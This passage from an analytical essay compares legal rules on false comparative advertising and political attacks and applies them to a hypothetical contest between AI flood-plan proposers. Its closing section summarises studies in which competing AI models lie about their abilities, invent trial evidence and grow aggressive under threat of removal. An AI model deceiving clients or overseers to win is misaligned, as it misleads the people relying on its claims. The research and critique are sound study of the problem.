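The third condition is useful against the selective comparisons that Barone and Miniard studied. A phone with a better battery and four worse features could still win a comparison based only on battery life, but a court could ask whether battery life was a representative feature. In a contest between flood plans, the town could decide beforehand which features count.

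The fourth condition is harder to apply, because nearly any true criticism lowers a rival's standing. But the directive allows advertisers to highlight differences objectively, so the condition makes most sense as a ban on criticism that goes further than the comparison requires. System A could then say that B's wall would flood the village, but not that anyone who builds walls is a fool. A town that copied the condition without explaining it might ban both statements.

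EU member states must also let courts and regulators demand evidence for an advertiser's claim, within a short time if the claim is a comparison, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. Courts and regulators can stop an unlawful comparison before publication, without proof that it caused any loss or that the advertiser was careless. Pizza Hut might have done better under these rules, since a court could have asked Papa John's to show that filtered water improves the dough.

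Making critics prove their claims can exclude true criticism that is hard to prove. Suppose proposers write 100 comments about each other's plans. The evidence shows that 50 are true and 20 are false. Nobody can settle the other 30 in time, and half of those are true. If the target has to disprove a comment to keep it from the engineer, the engineer reads 80 comments, 15 of them false. If the critic has to prove it, the engineer reads 50 true comments but misses 15 others that are also true. The town could reduce this loss by showing the engineer the unsettled comments, labelled as unconfirmed.

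### Comparing a large shop with a small one

Even a comparison of exact prices can fail to be objective. In December 2012 the French supermarket chain Carrefour began a television campaign comparing its prices for 500 leading-brand products with those of Intermarché and other competitors. It promised to refund twice the difference to anyone who found a lower price, according to *Comparative advertising based on prices in shops of different formats and sizes*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody. But Carrefour had compared prices in its own large shops with prices in Intermarché's smaller ones. The only on-screen hint of this was the word "super" in smaller letters under Intermarché's name, according to *Comparative advertising based on prices in shops of different formats/sizes*, by the law firm Eubelius.

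Larger shops can often charge less. Suppose Carrefour and a rival chain both sell the same basket of groceries for €95 in large shops and €100 in small ones. Carrefour could compare its large shops with the rival's small ones and truthfully advertise that its basket was €5 cheaper, although a customer who switched to a Carrefour shop of the same size would save nothing.

ITM, the company behind Intermarché, sued, and the Paris Court of Appeal asked the European Court of Justice how to interpret the directive. In *Carrefour Hypermarches* (2017), the European court ruled that such a comparison may not be objective when both chains have shops of various sizes, but that the ad is misleading only if it doesn't tell consumers about the difference in size. As EUbusiness reported, this information must be clear and appear in the ad itself. The court left the Paris judges to decide whether Carrefour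 had met this condition.

The judgment relies on disclosure, which worked poorly in the FDA's experiments on drug prices. Requiring Carrefour to compare shops of the same size would have protected shoppers who miss the small print. System A could mislead similarly by comparing the cost per house of pumps in a large city with the cost per house of a wall in a village. The town can prevent this by making every proposer calculate costs for the same site and the same flood.

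### How a possible penalty makes a claim believable

*With a Little Help from My Enemy* (Barigozzi, Garella and Peitz, 2009) shows that penalties for false comparisons can give buyers a reason to believe a comparison they can't check. In the paper's model, a new firm competes with an established one whose product buyers know to be good. The new firm has private but imperfect information about its own product. It can run a vague ad, which nobody can challenge, or claim that its product is as good as the established firm's. If it makes the comparison, the established firm can sue, and the court discovers the truth.

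Suppose that being believed would increase the new firm's profit by $8 million. If its product is inferior, the established firm will find proof 80 percent of the time. If the court then finds the product inferior, the new firm must pay the established firm $11 million in damages. Each side pays $1 million for its own lawyers, whoever wins. A new firm that knows its product is inferior therefore expects to lose 80 percent of $12 million, or $9.6 million. Because this is more than the $8 million it would gain, it doesn't make the claim.

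Now suppose the new firm's early tests were promising, so its product is 80 percent likely to be good. The firm will lose in court only if the product is inferior and the established firm finds out, which has a 16 percent chance. Its expected penalty is $1.9 million, so the comparison is still worthwhile. Buyers who hear the comparison can infer that the tests went well, even if they don't trust the firm to be honest, because they can trust that it wants to avoid a penalty.

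The size of the damages affects the new firm's expected gain from making the comparison. The table shows this gain if buyers believe the comparison, excluding product development costs.

| Damages | When the established firm sues | Gain if the product is inferior | Gain if early tests were promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | When it has proof | $3.2 million | $7.0 million |
| $11 million | When it has proof | −$1.6 million | $6.1 million |
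| $38 million | Always | −$31.0 million | −$0.6 million |

If damages were $5 million, firms with inferior products would also make the claim, so buyers couldn't rely on it. A firm with promising test results could still distinguish itself by visibly spending at least $3.2 million more on advertising, because a firm that knew its product was inferior would gain nothing by doing the same.

With damages of $38 million, even a firm with promising tests won't advertise the comparison, because the established firm would sue even if it looked for a flaw and found none. There would still be about a 5 percent chance that the product is inferior, and 5 percent of $38 million is $1.9 million, more than the $1 million the established firm would spend on lawyers. Making the loser pay both sides' lawyers would solve the problem in this example. The established firm would no longer sue without proof, and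 the firm with promising tests would expect to gain $1.6 million from the comparison.

In the model, if the established firm sues only when it has proof, every firm the court punishes has made an honest mistake, because firms that know their products are inferior never make the claim. The court can't excuse these mistakes because it can't check what the firms believed.

Barigozzi and colleagues assume that courts don't make mistakes, and expect comparisons to be less informative where courts often err. Damages also have to be a realistic threat. Barigozzi and colleagues cite a 1986 case in which a court awarded U-Haul, a truck rental company, $40 million over a competitor's ads, but Barigozzi and Peitz report that damages were uncommon in Lanham Act cases. The 2009 article also cites the award to Pizza Hut without mentioning that the appeals court had overturned it nine years earlier.

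The established firm is a good watchdog in the model because it often knows more about the product than a regulator would, and can't credibly promise not to sue. But rivals can miss misleading claims too. Barigozzi and colleagues mention the fruit drink Ribena, whose maker had misled consumers for decades until two schoolgirls in New Zealand tested it for a chemistry project.

A penalty doesn't have to stop all exaggeration for consumers to learn a product's true quality. In the model of *Non-comparative versus Comparative Advertising as a Quality Signal*, exaggerating is costly but firms do it anyway, and consumers still work out the true quality because they know how much to discount the firms' claims. This is difficult for consumers, and the buyers in the *Trust me* experiment didn't manage it.

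For flood plans, the timing of the check may matter more than the penalty. Barigozzi and colleagues note that a comparison can be believable even without damages if the court rules before people buy. If the town checks a comment before the engineer chooses a plan, the proposer gains little from a false one. The town would still need penalties for comments that nobody can check for years, such as a warning about the upkeep of A's pumps. Those penalties would work only if the proposer, or the company behind it, still cared about winning the town's contests when the check was made.

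### Slow justice and silenced criticism

Courts have rarely decided these disputes in time to help the people who saw the ads. Pizza Hut's dispute with Papa John's lasted two years and involved a lawsuit and two complaints to the NAD, according to an earlier report in Just Food. The European ruling on Carrefour came more than four years after the campaign began, and the Paris court still had to apply it. The Supreme Court decided the Bose case nearly 14 years after the review.

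Self-regulation can be faster, but it doesn't always change an advertiser's behaviour. According to AT&T, a competitor, the NAD objected to versions of T-Mobile's claim to save customers 20 percent in 2022, in 2024 and twice in 2025. AT&T alleges that T-Mobile deliberately asked for extensions and delayed corrections to keep misleading ads running. In January 2026, eight months after the NAD's decision in the same case, the NAD's appeal board found that T-Mobile had failed to follow the board's recommendations on savings claims, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026). T-Mobile also declined to take part in an inquiry into its 5G claims, citing AT&T's lawsuit, and BBB National Programs referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission.

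Complaining is also expensive. Consumer surveys cost a lot, and a challenger that withdraws a complaint after the NAD finds it unsuitable for the fast track forfeits $5,000. These costs discourage weak complaints, but also good ones from small firms. An AI proposer could write a complaint with almost no effort, so system B might challenge every comment about its wall in the hope of getting some removed. Penalising proposers for failed complaints, perhaps by allowing them fewer comments in the next contest, would discourage this.

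Firms can use the law against true criticism. Barigozzi and Peitz describe how the tractor maker Deere sued a competitor, MTD, over an ad that altered Deere's logo. The court found MTD's comparisons true, but still barred the ad because it violated a New York law against damaging famous trade marks. MTD could presumably have made the same comparisons without altering the logo, so the ruling restricted how MTD presented its criticism more than the criticism itself.

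The threat of a lawsuit can make advertisers cautious. After Papa John's lost at trial, its lawyer told The Christian Science Monitor that other clients were calling to ask whether their slogans were safe (*Tall-claims court*). We can't tell from these cases how often firms drop true comparisons for fear of being sued, because there is no record of the ads they never made.

AT&T's dispute with the NAD is the clearest warning for anyone designing rules for proposers. If AT&T's account is right, an accusation was enough to make television networks pause an ad that the NAD later accepted. The NAD took eight weeks to withdraw its demand. AT&T could then resume its campaign, but a proposer couldn't resume a contest that the engineer had already decided. If system A's comment about the village were removed while somebody investigated a complaint about it, the town might choose the wall before the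 comment was restored. It would be safer to leave the comment in place, mark it as disputed, and postpone the choice until someone has run the river model.

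## Legal rules on false attacks between candidates

Suppose the owner of a pizzeria runs for mayor, and somebody advertises that the pizzeria uses meat past its date. The claim is false, but the advertiser believed it. If a competing pizzeria placed the ad, the owner can win under the Lanham Act, the law Pizza Hut used against Papa John's, because an honest mistake is no defence. But the Act covers only commercial advertising. If a rival candidate placed the ad, the owner would have to sue for defamation and would almost certainly lose, because American courts make defamation very hard for a politician to prove.

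### Actual malice

The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which a city commissioner in Alabama had sued the newspaper over a civil rights advertisement containing factual errors. The Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win damages only if the speaker made a false statement with *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later rulings extended the rule to candidates and held that a speaker is reckless only if they had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. The candidate must also prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

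Actual malice concerns what the speaker believed about a statement's truth, not ill will. A candidate who hates an opponent but sincerely believes a false accusation is not liable for it. The Court feared that if critics had to pay damages for honest mistakes, they would also withhold true statements they couldn't prove.

A 2010 race for the Iowa Senate shows how much the rule protects. Rick Bertrand, the Republican candidate, had sold a diabetes medicine for the drug company Takeda. A different division of Takeda sold a sleeping pill, and regulators had criticised an ad that seemed to market it to children. The Democrat, Rick Mullin, ran a television ad that called Bertrand a sales agent for "the most unethical company in the world" and said on screen that "Bertrand's company" had marketed a sleep drug to children. Bertrand had never sold the pill. At a public debate he called the ad false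 and demanded that Mullin stop it, and he sued the next day. Mullin kept running the ad until two days before the election, which Bertrand won by 222 votes.

A jury awarded Bertrand $31,000 from Mullin and $200,000 from the state Democratic Party, but Iowa's Supreme Court reversed the verdict. In *Rick Bertrand v. Rick Mullin and the Iowa Democratic Party*, Chief Justice Cady (2014) accepted that the ad could falsely imply that Bertrand had sold the pill. But Mullin and the party hadn't known this was false, because they had never checked which division Bertrand worked in. Mullin had disliked the script and called a rewrite "less vile", but his doubts were about its tone, not its truth. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Bertrand's lawyers at the Goosmann Law Firm (2014).

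Cady quotes the Supreme Court's earlier admission that the test arguably "puts a premium on ignorance". Under such a rule, system A would be safest if it never ran the river model before claiming that B's wall would flood the village. Citizens need room for mistakes because otherwise a government could punish its critics. But a town that sets rules for comments on its own flood scheme has much less reason to protect careless claims.

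Bertrand's public denial didn't establish that Mullin knew his statement was false, partly because Cady thought a debate in front of voters was a poor place to alert an opponent to an error. Cady added that someone who repeats a statement after learning that it is unambiguously false risks a finding of actual malice. The town could apply this by letting System B send its evidence to System A privately. System A would then have to withdraw the comment or answer the evidence, and could no longer plead ignorance.

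### Ohio's complaints before election day

Ohio went further than defamation law by making it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread a false statement about a candidate in campaign material in order to affect the election. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, accused Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. According to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, the group also planned billboards, but the billboard company refused to sell it space after Driehaus threatened to sue. Driehaus also complained to the Ohio Elections Commission, and ten days later, on 14 October, a panel of the commission found "probable cause" to take the complaint further.

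Probable cause meant only that the complaint deserved a full hearing. If the full commission then found clear and convincing evidence of a violation, it could refer the case to a prosecutor, and a conviction could bring six months in prison or a $5,000 fine. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, so the commission never decided whether the accusation was false. His separate defamation claim against the group failed, as the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Ends Driehaus's Defamation Case* reports.

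The best account of how people abused this process is *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine* (DeWine, 2014), which Ohio's attorney general submitted to the Supreme Court while his office was defending the process. DeWine told the Court that anyone could complain, including an opponent. Shortly before an election, a panel normally had to meet within three days. It had to notify the press, but it didn't have to hear evidence or let the accused speak. Many voters took a finding of probable cause as the state's verdict that someone had lied. A campaign that complained in the last days could therefore get a damaging headline and leave its opponent no time to clear their name.

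In the two weeks before an election, a panel found probable cause against a union over a statement it had made. The full commission found a violation, by four votes to three, the day before the election. A year and a half after the election, an appeals court ruled for the union, finding that the statement was ambiguous and that the union's reading of it was rational.

DeWine also reports what happened to complaints about statements on candidates between 2001 and 2010:

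| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No probable cause | 260 | 51% |
| Complainant withdrew or stopped pursuing it | 112 | 22% |
| Dismissed after a hearing | 48 | 9% |
| Violation found | 90 | 18% |

DeWine treats the 112 abandoned complaints, most of them dropped after the election, as a sign that the complainants only wanted the early finding. That is plausible, but people with valid complaints also have little reason to pursue them once the election is over. The commission found a violation in 90 of the 138 cases it decided after a hearing, or 65 percent. These figures are better evidence that the process was too slow than that most serious complaints were dishonest.

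In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the Susan B. Anthony List could challenge the law, according to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*. A district court then struck it down, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit agreed in 2016. Chief Judge Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, relied on a 2012 ruling that even deliberate lies have some constitutional protection. Ohio could restrict political speech only with a law narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose. Protecting elections was compelling enough, but Cole found five faults in the design:

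- Decisions could come too late to help voters, while preliminary findings did damage early.
- Nobody screened out frivolous complaints before the first hearing.
- The law covered trivial falsehoods, such as a lie about a candidate's shoe size.
- It applied to messengers, including the billboard company.
- It harmed campaigns that had broken no rule, yet often failed to punish those that had, or to help their victims, in time.

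A better-designed law might also be struck down. Cole cites another appeals court, which ruled against Minnesota's version and said that no amount of tailoring could save it. Courts in Massachusetts and Washington state had struck down similar laws.

Ohio's experience suggests a problem with labelling a contested comment "disputed" and leaving it where the town's engineer can see it. If B can get that label just by complaining, it will work like a finding of probable cause. A reviewer should see some evidence from B before adding it. Unlike Ohio, the town can postpone its choice until the reviewer has finished.

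### South Australia's election umpire

South Australia has banned some false campaign claims since 1985. Section 113 of its Electoral Act makes it an offence to publish an election ad containing a supposed statement of fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The claim must be both inaccurate and misleading, so an ad that misleads with true facts is legal. The rule also doesn't cover opinions or predictions. The penalty is up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for an organisation.

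Sincere belief doesn't excuse whoever wrote the ad. According to the Susan McKinnon Foundation's *Truth in Political Advertising Interim Report* (2024), the law's defence is available only to people who took no part in deciding the content and couldn't reasonably have known it was wrong. Mullin approved the script, so he couldn't have used this defence.

The state's electoral commissioner judges complaints and can ask an advertiser to withdraw an ad or publish a retraction, but only a court can enforce the request. In the 2022 campaign, Labor advertised that "ramping", in which ambulances queue outside full hospitals, was "worse than ever". Farrell (2026) reports in *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws. Why doesn't everyone else?* that ambulances had spent 1,522 hours waiting that February, down from 2,868 the previous October. The commissioner asked Labor to withdraw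 the ad and publish a retraction. This corrected the exaggeration, but a voter could still reasonably have considered ramping a serious problem.

The Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA) received 117 allegations of misleading advertising in 2022. According to ECSA's *After the election*, it found no breach in 83 of them and had too little evidence to assess another 10. It acted on the remaining 24, mostly by requesting retractions (nine) or withdrawals (11), and referred nobody for prosecution. About one complaint in five succeeded, much as in Ohio. But the two rates measure different things, because South Australia's commissioner needs only to find a breach more likely than not and doesn't have to show that anyone knew the claim was false.

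Speed has been a problem there too. In 2018 ECSA resolved 85 percent of all complaints within five business days, but in 2022 it missed the five-day target in most cases. The commission doesn't do its own research, so the complainant has to supply the proof, and the advertiser must then get a chance to reply. Some advertisers also argued over the wording of a retraction, which delayed it by days. In the 2026 election, early voting opened a week before polling day, according to ECSA's *Candidate Briefing Session* (2026), so a correction that takes five business days can easily come after some people have voted.

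Parties do seem to write their ads more carefully. Yee-Fui Ng, a law professor at Monash University, wrote the interim report and based her final one, *‘Truth in Political Advertising’ Laws* (Ng, 2024), on 34 interviews with politicians, party officials, electoral commissioners and others. The South Australian interviewees said party directors and lawyers now check the wording of every ad, and all denied that the law discouraged legitimate speech. But most of them work in large organisations with lawyers, and an independent candidate might be more cautious. The interviews also can't show whether voters' beliefs became more accurate.

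Parties also use the complaints to attack each other. Ng's interviewees described rivals filing several at once to distract each other, then publicising the rulings. In one news release, the Premier of South Australia (2024) announced that the umpire had found that the opposition Liberals "lied" about a "lettuce tax". A breach of section 113 requires only that a statement be inaccurate and misleading, so the release presented a finding of error as a finding of dishonesty. If the town publishes rulings on proposers' comments, it should state whether it found a mistake or a deliberate falsehood.

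Parties and candidates usually comply, but not always. Interviewees described a party's refusal to retract in 2022 as unprecedented, but SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims* reports an earlier dispute in which Labor's Senator Gallacher retracted a statement while the Liberals' Steven Marshall declined to withdraw his.

The Australian Capital Territory copied the rule and first used it in an election in 2024. Ng's *Truth in Political Advertising in the ACT* reports that there were very few complaints and that parties hadn't changed how they checked their ads. Ng suggests this may be because ads there already cite their sources. If so, requiring ads to cite evidence might achieve much of what the ban is meant to achieve.

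Campaigners want other Australian states to adopt laws like South Australia's against misleading political ads. In The New Daily's *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that promotes these laws, argues that South Australia's law has improved debate and needs only a handful of staff. More than 31,500 people signed a petition for a similar law in New South Wales. The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reported that parliament debated the petition in November 2026, but neither the government nor the main opposition committed to the law.

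### Britain and the Woolas case

British law protects a candidate's character more than their policies. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 forbids false statements of fact about a candidate's "personal character or conduct" that are meant to affect the election result. Speakers have a defence if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it.

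In May 2010 Phil Woolas, a Labour member of parliament, kept his seat, Oldham East and Saddleworth, by 103 votes. His campaign literature had claimed that his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, was courting Muslim extremists who advocated violence. That November an election court ruled that Woolas had made false statements about Watkins's character without believing them. It annulled the result and barred Woolas from the House of Commons for three years. The High Court later overturned one of the findings but upheld the outcome, and Labour won the new election with another candidate.

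Annulment is a much stronger deterrent than a retraction, but voters in Oldham had to wait eight months for a new election. The law also doesn't cover false claims about policy, and the engineer mainly needs protection from false claims about the plans. If the town copied the law, system A could not falsely accuse system C of bribery, but it could still make up a figure for the number of mosquitoes in C's wetland.

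The rules differ most in what they cover and how they treat honest mistakes:

| Rule | False statements covered | Can an honest mistake break it? |
|---|---|---|
| US law on commercial ads | Facts about products that affect buyers | Yes |
| US defamation law for candidates | Facts that damage a reputation | No |
| Ohio, until 2014 | Any fact about a candidate | No |
| South Australia | Material facts in election ads | Yes |
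| Britain, section 106 | Facts about personal character or conduct | Only without reasonable grounds |

### Attacks made with AI

Legislators have been more willing to restrict fake recordings than false statements. A deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation) that circulated during Australia's 2025 federal election showed the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, speaking Mandarin and proposing to ban the Aboriginal flag. Under new rules in place for South Australia's March 2026 election, campaigns need a person's written consent to distribute an AI-generated ad that simulates them doing something they didn't do. Other AI-generated ads must carry a label. The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$10,000 for an organisation, according to the Electoral Commission of South Australia.

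The commission's briefing for candidates defines these ads as containing audio or pictures "generated wholly by artificial intelligence". That definition might not cover a genuine video in which AI has changed one sentence, although such a video could be more convincing than a complete fake. Farrell found no reports of complaints about misleading advertising by the day before the vote, but that is weak evidence that the rules worked, because not every complaint reaches the news.

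New South Wales also banned some AI-generated political material in 2026. In its *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026), the Australian Electoral Commission asked for views on labelling deepfakes.

American courts have treated such laws much as they treated Ohio's. In August 2025 a federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two California laws on deceptive AI-made election content. One banned people from distributing it near an election, and Mendez found that this violated freedom of speech. The other required large online platforms to block or label it, which conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

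Flood plans raise a similar problem, because system A could attach a realistic video of B's wall collapsing. A label saying that AI made the video would not help the engineer, since AI made everything else in the contest too. The town should ask for the river model and the assumptions behind the video, so that someone can check whether the wall would fail.

### Making candidates approve their own attacks

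Since 2002, American law has required candidates for federal office to appear or speak in their own television ads and say that they approve the message. Supporters hoped that candidates would be embarrassed to endorse an attack personally, but there is little sign that they were. Geer found that the content of presidential ads was still mostly negative in 2008, the second presidential election under the rule, though attacks might have been even more common without it.

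The rule may even have helped some attackers. In the experiments reported in *How Encouraging Niceness Can Incentivize Nastiness* (Minah Jung and Clayton Critcher, 2018), people responded more favourably to attacks on an opponent's policies when the ads included the approval statement, apparently because it made the ads seem more credible. The town should be careful with any stamp showing that a comment complies with its rules, because the engineer might think somebody has checked the facts.

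Ads by outside groups must state who is responsible for them but don't need a candidate's approval. They are also much more often negative than the candidates' own ads. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky's *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015) found a reason for candidates to leave attacks to others. Candidates suffered less backlash when a party or group attacked for them, probably because many voters didn't connect the ad with the candidate. The approval rule doesn't fully explain the shift to outside groups, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 also freed them to spend far more. But requiring attackers to sign their attacks discourages them only if they can't get someone else to sign. The town would therefore need to know who built and paid for every critic, including the supposedly independent ones.

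### Checking the facts of an attack

Fact-checkers can dispute an ad without a law or a court, though they can't stop it from running. Ansolabehere and Iyengar found that the CNN fact-checks they tested backfired, but later experiments were more encouraging. Kim Fridkin, Patrick Kenney and Amanda Wintersieck found in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire* (2015) that people who read a fact-check disputing a negative ad thought the ad less accurate and less useful, and were less likely to accept its claims.

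People may accept a correction without changing their choice. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) tested fact-checks of claims that Donald Trump made about crime and jobs during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but didn't change how much they liked him. Those claims were about the state of the country, so the experiments don't show whether the target of a false attack recovers after a correction. An engineer might likewise accept that C's wetland won't breed mosquitoes and still feel uneasy about it. The town could test for this by giving some engineers the false comment with its correction and others neither, then comparing their ratings of C.

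Politicians may also be more careful when they expect to be fact-checked. Before the 2012 election, Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in nine states, warning them that fact-checkers were watching and that a bad rating could damage their reputations. *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that these legislators were less likely than others to get a negative rating or have their accuracy publicly questioned. Such criticism was rare in both groups, so the estimate rests on few cases, and the study covered all inaccurate statements, not just attacks. A proposer would have more reason to take the warning seriously, because the town could promise to check every comment.

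## What AI systems say when they are rewarded for beating rivals

A town needs rules against false comments only if proposers would write such comments. Several research teams have tested how honestly AI systems compete in simulated contests. Most of these experiments counted the lies that competitors told about themselves, and only two recorded how competitors treated their rivals.

### Bidders who had to disappoint the client or lie

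*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation called the Bidding Arena, in which two AI bidders compete for a client's contract in 50 different scenarios. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. Bidder A is a junior developer who needs $3,500 and 21 days, and bidder B is a senior developer who needs $6,500 and 10 days. Each bidder knows the client's requirements and its own limits, but the client sees only what the bidders write.

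Six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the bidders. An older model, GPT-4o, played both the client and an auditor. The auditor compared every message with the private limits of the bidder that wrote it. In the single-bid setting, each bidder wrote one proposal without seeing the other's. In the cross-examination setting, the bidders read each other's messages and could question them. In the repeated setting, a bidder could revise its strategy after seeing how it had done.

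The researchers measured how often each bidder won, how many sessions contained at least one false claim, how many different false claims a bidder made per session, and what share of its messages contained a false claim. Some bidders had permission to misrepresent themselves, while others were only told to highlight their strengths. The table averages the published results across models and both bidders.

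| Setting | Permission to deceive | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bid | Not mentioned | 88% | 3.3 |
| Cross-examination | Not mentioned | 87% | 3.3 |
| Single bid | Given | 94% | 3.5 |
| Cross-examination | Given | 94% | 4.3 |

Bidders without permission to make false claims still made them in almost nine sessions out of ten, and the prospect of a challenge hardly changed that. Bidders with permission made more false claims under cross-examination, perhaps because they had more messages to write. Cross-examination did not favour the more honest bidder either. In 11 of the 14 match-ups, the bidder that won more often also made more false claims, though usually only slightly more.

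These rates are probably much higher than a town would see, because the contest was designed to reward lying. In the online shop scenario, an honest bidder has to admit that it will miss the deadline or exceed the budget. The client had instructions to check whether each bidder had promised to meet the requirements, and a bidder caught lying faced no penalty. A town would create the same temptation if it set a budget and a deadline that no flood plan could meet.

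The figures also have an unexplained inconsistency. In the single-bid setting, a bidder writes only one message per session, so the share of sessions containing a false claim should equal the share of messages containing one. But for the Qwen model without permission to deceive, the published figures are 88 percent of sessions and 52 percent of messages.

More importantly, the auditor checked each bidder only against its own limits. If bidder B falsely told the client that A always delivers late, the lie would not appear in these numbers. The Bidding Arena therefore shows how much AI systems exaggerate their own abilities, but not whether they falsely criticise their rivals.

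### What one bidder learned from losing

In the repeated setting, one of the two bidders reflected on why it had won or lost and then rewrote its own instructions once. When it had no permission to deceive, its average win rate rose from 6 to 37 percent. The share of sessions with a false claim rose from 88 to 94 percent, and false claims per session rose from 3.3 to 3.7.

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception because deception helps them win. But after a single revision, the bidders won about six times as often while making only a tenth more false claims, so they probably learned something else as well, such as how to address the client's requirements directly. It is also strange that the two bidders' win rates before the revision added up to 16 percent at most, since the client was supposed to name one of them as the winner. The researchers also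 claim that deception is a stable outcome, which a single revision can't show.

Telling bidders to stay honest didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, some bidders revised their strategies after being advised not to lie. With this advice, Gemini won every contest, and the share of messages with a false claim fell to about 40 percent. Yet Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, more than bidders who had revised their strategies without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as more intense rhetoric, but they define it as a count of false claims, so the advised bidders seem to have put more false claims into fewer messages.

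### Training on what an audience prefers

When a bidder rewrites its instructions, the underlying model stays the same, but training changes it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win over customers, voters or social media users. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the model was then trained to write more like the message most of them preferred. A second version also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons.

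GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about 1,024 new items in each field. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
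| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Populism in elections | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

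El and Zou mostly report relative changes, which sound more alarming than absolute ones. The rise from 0.91 to 1.43 percent is a 57 percent increase, but it amounts to about five more misleading sales pitches in 1,024. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation almost tripled.

Two results don't fit the claim that models gain an audience by becoming less honest. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing, beating its untrained version in 50.1 percent of comparisons after training on choices and 50.5 percent after training on choices and reasons. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama with the 6.3 percent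 gain showed a 5.7 percent rise in deceptive marketing.

Real people also preferred sales pitches from a trained version of Llama, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). Deception can't explain much of this advantage, because misrepresentation had risen by only 0.3 percentage points.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by a biography. Misrepresentation and populism rose again on average, but disinformation in elections didn't, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

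The models in this experiment had no rival product to criticise, since both messages promoted the same one. The election messages came closest to an attack. For one candidate, the untrained model wrote of a "defender of our Constitution", and the trained versions added that the "radical progressive left" was assaulting the Constitution, which turned self-praise into something like a contrast advertisement.

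More intensive training can have much larger effects, even without a competitor. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models were supposed to use only the evidence on record, but their reward depended almost entirely on how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. With a juror that initially rated conviction only 10 percent likely, the models invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards.

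The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising invented evidence when the researchers asked them about it, but the bidders in the Bidding Arena acknowledged all their lies afterwards unless they had been encouraged to deceive. A proposer trained like the prosecutors might make false claims about B's wall without recognising them as false. A rule like the American one for attacks on candidates, which punishes only deliberate or reckless falsehoods, could then leave many of those claims unpunished.

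Wei and colleagues got the best balance of honesty and persuasiveness by combining instructions about acceptable arguments, a few honest examples, and penalties for misconduct during training. Teaching the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest.

### Insults, boasts and the effect of a judge

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looked at how competing AI models treat each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed the same task over several rounds. In the competitive version, they were told that only one proposal could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another AI model scored their messages from 0 to 4 for aggressiveness, puffery and inflammatory language.

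| Task | Behaviour | No competition | Competition | Competition with a neutral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | Aggressiveness | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Persuasive essays | Puffery | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Persuasive essays | Inflammatory language | 0.24 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Research proposals | Aggressiveness | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.18 |
| Research proposals | Puffery | 0.74 | 2.62 | 1.76 |
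| Research proposals | Inflammatory language | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

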